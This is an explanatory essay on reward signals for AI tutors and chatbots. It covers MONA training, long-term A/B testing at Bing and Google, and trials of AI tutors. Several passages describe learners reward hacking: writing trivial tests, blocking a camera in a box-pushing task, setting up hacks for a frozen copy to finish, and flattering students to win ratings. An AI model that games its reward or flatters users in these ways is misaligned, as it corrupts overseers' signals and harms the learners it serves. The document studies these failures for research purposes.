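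It is less clear why the MONA learner wrote good tests. An easy test can be correct, so an overseer who checks only correctness should give it full marks. Filan (2025) raised this with Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, in the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thinks the language model that rated the tests also gave somewhat higher ratings to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a rater that ignored thoroughness. Lindner considers the rater realistic, since a person who couldn't fully judge the tests would still find ten identical ones odd.

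That is a fair defence, though it narrows the claim for MONA. One-step training removes the pressure towards bad tests, but any pressure towards good ones has to come from the overseer or from what the model already tends to do.

The researchers varied the horizon in a toy problem. A learner on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the learner is meant to score only once. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. With accurate forecasts, the one-step learner did the task as intended, while learners with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, the one-step learner failed more often and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without the learner blocking the camera.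 A designer would need a separate measurement to find that horizon, because blocking the camera raises the observed reward.

A third task, in which a language model reviewed loan applications, showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the box-pushing problem to test what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. In the original team's published data, a neural network given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained using MONA with ideal approval never hacked and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

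This doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe because, as Heath also notes, a program that mostly fails at everything has little opportunity to hack. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the program might learn the task, or it might learn to block the camera. Whether learned approval is safe is the important open question for a tutor, since nobody has an ideal forecast of what a lesson will do for a student.

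### Whether the judge should see the outcome

Liang and colleagues want judges to see what followed from a conversation before they rate it, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to keep observed consequences out of the approval.

The case for showing the judge outcomes is strongest when a single reply can mislead the judge. Suppose flattery earns an immediate rating of 9, but its true benefit is still 4. Under MONA, flattery then scores 9, against 8 for telling and 15 − t for teaching. The tutor teaches for the first five or six sessions and flatters for the rest, for a total benefit of 80 or 85 instead of 101. A judge who saw what the flattering session had achieved would give it 4, and the tutor would have no reason to choose it.

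Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and say that MONA can't solve sycophancy in single replies. The hindsight method addresses that problem, and it worked in the shopping experiments described earlier. Liang and colleagues found that it also worked for simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. Models they had trained only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

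The case for withholding outcomes is strongest when an early action can distort them. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training but had a frozen copy of the model complete the task after each action, and used the final result in place of the original approval. Reward hacking returned. The learner could no longer coordinate with its own later actions, but it learned to set up hacks for the frozen model to complete.

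The tutor example shows why. If the overseer looks up the later ratings instead of forecasting the benefit, flattery in session t gets an approval of 2 × (10 − t). Flattery then scores 25 in the first session, and teaching scores 14. The tutor flatters in nine sessions, as it did with a ten-session horizon, even though its own horizon is still one step.

Farquhar and colleagues describe ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the tutor.

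| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A teacher asks whether the reply would help if the teacher took over the course | The teacher rejects good plans that only the tutor could carry out |
| A teacher forecasts how useful the reply will be if the tutor carries on | The tutor may persuade the teacher |
| Specialists or a prediction market forecast the result | They may predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from flattery |
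| A teacher takes over and finishes the course, and the result counts | The tutor may nudge the teacher into completing the hack |
| The tutor finishes the course with a simulated student | The tutor can exploit anything the simulation includes |
| The tutor finishes the real course | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used the second kind, an overseer's forecast. Hindsight simulation ranks lower because a simulated result influences the rating. This risk was small in the shop, where the chatbot had no later step to prepare for after the purchase, but it is larger for a tutor with nine more sessions.

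In the podcast, Filan described the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer's forecasts can be wrong. If an AI is writing a book, for example, the overseer might approve the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda. One-step training then rewards the start of a bad long-term plan. Lindner's general answer is that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the first steps of most hacks will look too strange for that. This seems right for ten identical tests or a blocked camera, but less so for flattery, which many people would mistake for encouragement.

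### The price of a short horizon

A policy trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. Missing the move would have had no benefit in Go, because the score is exactly what the designers want. When the score is a student's rating, a surprising plan that raises it may be a brilliant lesson or a clever form of flattery, and the designers can't tell which from the rating.

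Looking further ahead doesn't always help, even on the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a one-step learner earns a total of 91 and a two-step learner −91, because the step that looks best over two moves leads to a large loss on the third. In conversations, the benefit of a longer horizon depends on how well the designer can simulate the other person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on single replies with training over whole simulated conversations. Even the best assistant trained with a role-playing language model as the user did worse than the one trained on single replies. Only training with a more humanlike simulator consistently matched or beat single-reply training. A designer with a poor simulator may therefore do no worse by keeping the horizon short.

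Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and that developers should first improve their monitoring. They proposed MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect. Developers now train agents on tasks of a hundred turns or more, so that advice may already be out of date for agents, though less so for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

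### Which conditions favour which approach

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams studied different failures. Liang and colleagues studied judges who were wrong about a single conversation, while Farquhar and colleagues studied learners that used one step to corrupt the score for another. A designer can choose between the approaches by looking at what the policy can influence before the outcome arrives.

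Outcomes are the better guide when the policy can't affect how they are measured. For example, nothing the policy says can change whether a television has 8K resolution. A test a year later, with new questions set and marked by strangers, is nearly as good, because a tutor's flattery can't raise the student's score. With a measure like that, even a farsighted learner chooses the plan worth 101.

Hindsight offers much less protection when the judge is the person the policy has been influencing. The flattered student may still rate the whole course highly a year later, and the converted Bob will endorse his conversion. In such cases, an overseer who hasn't been talking to the tutor should judge, before the tutor has had a chance to change the student.

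Forecasts are most useful where people understand the task well enough to recognise a good step. Teachers often know that a student should attempt a problem before seeing the solution, even if they can't say exactly how much it will help. Nobody knows as much about how years of daily conversation with a chatbot will affect a person. An overseer's forecast of those effects may be little better than a guess, and MONA would train the chatbot to follow it.

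*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes following users over time to measure effects such as the loss of their own skills, and turning the results into rewards or limits for training. These measurements would supply information that immediate ratings lack, but the paper proposes that the system infer some of the effects from users' responses, which the chatbot influences every day. A separate test of what people can do without the chatbot would be harder to distort.

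A designer can also use outcomes without rewarding the tutor for them directly. Teachers could improve their forecasts by studying the late test results of students who had other tutors. The new tutor would then train one session at a time on those forecasts, and its own students' late results would not count towards its reward. This gives the overseer some of the benefit of hindsight without giving the tutor a reason to prepare its students to be lenient. The forecasts would still have the weaknesses of any surrogate, especially for a way of teaching that nobody had tried.

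## Testing whether the signal still tracks welfare

Teachers can correct their forecasts using students' later results only if someone keeps collecting those results after the tutor is in use. Without long-term results, a harmful change can look like a success, as happened in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

### A bug that raised two measures of success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that showed some Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People who couldn't find an answer searched again, and clicked on more ads because the ads now compared well with the results. Bing's executives had set its share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, and a team that judged the experiment by queries and revenue would have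 kept the bug.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenter sets the number of users in each group, so only queries per session and sessions per user can respond to a change. Queries per session rises when people fail to find things. It falls when they succeed quickly, but also when they give up, so it is hard to interpret without knowing whether they finished the task. Sessions per user is a better guide, because people gradually come back less often when results are poor, as they did in the Bing experiment described earlier.

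Some invented figures show how the total can mislead.

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad results, first month | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22.8 |
| Bad results, some months later | 8 | 2.4 | 19.2 |

The total rises by 14% in the first month, although people have already begun to stay away. By the time the total falls below its old level, the company may have released the change to everyone.

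Most measures become more precise as an experiment runs longer, but Bing's margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month, because the differences between light and heavy users grew about as fast as the data accumulated. A company that relies on this measure needs more users in the experiment to get a more precise result.

A measure can also change because the way it is recorded changes. In another Bing experiment, some extra code slightly slowed the page after each click, and users seemed to click more. Several browsers cancel the message that logs a click if the user leaves the page too soon, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of these messages. The delay gave them time to arrive. Similarly, if a tutoring app starts saving work more reliably, its students could appear to solve more problems.

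### How Google isolated what users had learned

People who often see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see useful ones click more readily. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. Running an experiment for several months isn't enough to separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing more ads, which also varies with the season and with other updates. These variations can be larger than the learning.

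The solution was to add a group that gets the same treatment only briefly. Suppose Google tests a page with more ads for three months and then compares three groups on the same day. The click rates here are invented.

| Group | Page before today | Page today | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | Normal | 4.0 |
| Brief exposure | Normal | More ads | 5.0 |
| Long exposure | More ads | More ads | 4.4 |

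The immediate effect is +1.0 and the full effect after three months is +0.4. The brief and long groups see the same page on the same day, so the difference of −0.6 must come from what the long group experienced earlier. A one-day test would have measured only the +1.0. Google picks new people for the brief group every day, so it can follow the learning as it happens.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang also describe a simpler version in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. After the long treatment ends, everyone gets the same page, so any remaining difference between the groups is due to the earlier treatment. This version gives no result until the end, which can be months away.

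When Google tried ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked. In 2011 the company changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half. The researchers report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

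This is strong evidence that a short experiment can lead a company to the wrong decision, but weaker evidence about welfare, since Google mainly measured clicks on ads. The researchers also built a model to predict long-run effects from short-run measures, but they had few examples because each took about three months to produce. The effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict.

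LinkedIn used the same design to vary the number of ads in its feed. In Yan, Tiwana and colleagues' *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (2019), each long-exposure group had about a million members. The learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most were still growing after three months. Daily users adapted quickly, while occasional visitors changed more slowly but ended up changing more. Their response was visible in the number of different people who interacted with the feed, but barely in total feed activity, because frequent users produce most of that activity.

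### Practice with AI and exams without it

An exam without AI works like Google's simpler version. Both groups take the same exam without help, so any difference in their scores comes from how they studied. Researchers can also record practice scores, which makes education a good place to test whether an immediate signal tracks a later benefit.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another with ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer.

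KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who practised alone.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| ChatGPT limited to hints | 127% more | No difference |

For every 30 practice problems solved by students working alone, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved about 44 and students with hints solved about 68. A company that trained a tutor on practice scores would rank working alone last, although students who worked alone did as well on the test as those with hints and better than those with ordinary ChatGPT. Practice scores therefore made ordinary ChatGPT look helpful when it lowered test scores, and they greatly exaggerated the benefit of hints.

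Knowledge at Wharton reports that Hamsa Bastani worries students use such tools as a crutch, and the results fit that explanation. The hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain, even though students did far better while they had them. The trial covered only a few sessions, so over a year students might have learned to use the hints better or come to depend on them more.

### AI tutors in ordinary courses

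Three larger trials that reported results in 2026 tested AI tutors as part of normal teaching, and their results point in different directions.

In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) studied 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students. They randomly assigned half the classes to use the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but taught as usual. On a test written and run by an outside organisation, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

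Students with stronger prior mathematics skills gained more, with each standard deviation of skill adding about 0.2 to the effect. That implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. They randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and questions instead of answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or an estimated 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

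The students didn't use it much. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half the instructors added an AI assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. It also lowered recorded participation in online activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a drop that chance could more easily explain.

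These losses look too large for the assistant to have caused. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those users had only one session. If the whole loss came from users, they would have had to lose an average of about 0.37/0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student below the first percentile. Instructors may have taught or marked differently once their course had an assistant. With so few instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance.

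### Why the results differ

The trials tested different forms of AI tutoring. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the tutor was part of a teacher's planned lesson, and classes used it for about 15 hours on average. It asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. In Maryland, students chose whether to open the assistant, which explained things directly unless the instructor changed the setting. Only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer.

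The comparison groups differed too. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools already used other practice software in at least some of the comparison sessions, so there was less room for improvement. The Sierra Leone trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of new lessons, devices, work in pairs and Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

The most likely explanation for the pattern is that an AI tutor helps when a teacher builds it into the course and students have to think while using it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports this. Instructors in the trial designed their own uses of AI, and their students improved by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. But nobody has tested the explanation directly by randomly assigning teachers either to build the same tutor into a course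 or merely to offer it.

These results give little evidence of how long the learning lasts. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a small experiment in the same Tennessee district, in which AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the effect was positive but small, and too imprecise to establish a benefit.

### Checks for a system in use

A designer can apply the same methods to a tutor that is already in use.

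#### Choose the late outcome in advance

If a company tests twenty measures that haven't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The company can then report whichever result it likes, so it should name the main outcome, the measurement date and the method of analysis before it sees any results. For the tutor, the main outcome could be the unaided test a year after the course. The Tennessee researchers registered the state's annual exam as a main outcome alongside the district's own tests, so readers know to look for those results, which aren't in yet.

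#### Keep a group off the new policy

Comparing people who use a system with people who don't is a poor substitute for random assignment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI practice website used in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week on it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but more motivated students may have practised more.

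Before a test starts, the designer can give both groups the old policy and check that their results match. Kohavi and colleagues call this an A/A test and consider it their most useful tool for finding faults. Each experiment should also use new groups. A bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered three months later, so reusing them would have distorted the next test.

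#### Recruit enough people to survive drop-out

Suppose the company keeps 10% of students on the old tutor and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. It needs final results from about 870 students on the old tutor and 7,800 on the new one. If 30% drop out, it has to start with about 1,240 and 11,200.

Assigning whole classes raises these numbers further, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

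1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students in a class and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so the company would need about 4,200 students on the old tutor. This is why the margin in Sierra Leone was so wide. If the researchers had assigned that many students individually, it would have been about 0.1 on either side instead of 0.23.

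A large sample doesn't remove the bias that arises if different kinds of students leave each group. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of AI revision help in science, 33.2% of the comparison group left before the final test, against 27.7% of the AI group. The trial found a benefit of 0.33 standard deviations. As a rough check, suppose the extra students who stayed in the AI group, about 8% of those who remained, were all its highest scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing them would cut the benefit to about 0.18, little more than half the original.

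Dropping out can also be a sign of success. Students in the Tennessee programme left remedial classes when they improved, but Oreopoulos and Low kept testing them. Comparing only the students still in the classes would have excluded those the programme had helped most. This would hardly have changed their result, but a tutoring app that surveys only its active users could make a much larger error.

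#### Watch for novelty

People sometimes use a new feature because it is new or confusing. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a button on Microsoft's news homepage that had always opened Outlook.com. When Microsoft replaced it with one that opened the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. The increase shrank every day. The researchers, who stopped the experiment early, believe that confused users were clicking to see what worked.

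Subtracting the effect in the first week from the effect in a later week shows how far people have adapted. This is simpler than Google's design, but if the feature matters more in some seasons than others, a seasonal change will look like adaptation. The first few days are also too noisy to reveal a trend. In a 21-day experiment on a change that has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of final results. As more data arrives, the estimate usually drifts back towards zero, and a hopeful team may mistake the drift for users warming to the feature.

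With a chatbot, novelty can take weeks to wear off, as the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues found.

#### Measure something outside the product

The A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured ratings and usage, and both looked good. Higher usage isn't a reliable sign of benefit in education either. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), human tutors who encouraged children to use an AI reading platform raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but the children's achievement did not rise.

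In the Maryland study, students who had used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Students who seek less help from an AI might just be asking their teachers more, so it makes sense for a designer to record both. For a general chatbot, outside measures could include work done without it, time with friends, sleep and spending.

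#### Decide when to roll back

If the company waits for the results before deciding what counts as failure, the people who built the new version will have a reason to explain away a bad result. Suppose the new tutor's students score 0.04 standard deviations lower after a year, with a margin of error of 0.10 either way. The company would keep the tutor if its rule required proof of harm before withdrawal, but would withdraw it if the rule required ruling out a loss larger than 0.05.

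The stricter rule is better when harm is slow to appear and hard to undo, as when a student misses a year of algebra. The looser rule is reasonable for changing a button's colour. Either way, the company should decide in advance when it will look at the results, because checking five times at the usual 5% level and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. If serious distress or dangerous advice appears, the company should roll back the change immediately rather than wait for the late outcome.

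The University of Maryland's provost asked for a trial before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students. The university held off on a wider release after the results came out (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). This was sensible even if the assistant didn't cause the lower grades, because the trial gave no sign that offering it helped.

### Effects over years

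Even a test that passes all these checks usually covers only a small part of a person's life. The Tennessee trial lasted two school years, which is unusually long. The Sierra Leone trial included eight weeks of lessons, and its researchers say longer studies are still needed to find out whether the gains persist.

Designers can try to extend a curve beyond the data, as Google did with ad clicks, but curves that end far apart can look alike at first. For example, a harmful effect that grows towards a final size of 2 can initially look like one that grows faster towards a final size of 1.

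| Months of use | Final effect of 1 | Final effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Many years | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A three-month test with a margin of 0.1 can't tell these cases apart, although one ends up twice as harmful as the other.

Rare harms are also difficult to detect because they require very large trials. If a chatbot doubles the risk of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000, a trial needs about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large, but only if they could learn about disasters that happen outside the chat. In the meantime, they have to investigate individual cases, even though a single case rarely proves what caused it.

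The system also changes during a long test. Google updated Gemini midway through the Sierra Leone trial, and the researchers deliberately let classes use the new version, as ordinary schools would. A company could test a changing system for years by keeping a small random group on an old policy while everyone else gets each update. This would measure the combined effect of the updates, but not which one helped or harmed. The comparison group would have to agree to go without improvements, and the company should end the test if the new policy proves clearly better.

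People in the comparison group can still use other companies' AI. Maryland students without the assistant presumably had ChatGPT on their phones, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more tool. As AI becomes more common, it gets harder to find a comparison group that lives without it.

Random assignment within a group also misses changes that affect everyone. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers respond to a new policy. Similarly, if AI tutors are widely used, teachers may set different homework and employers may stop trusting grades, which would affect students with and without a tutor. Assigning the tutor to whole schools or towns would capture some local changes, but not a change in what employers across the country expect.
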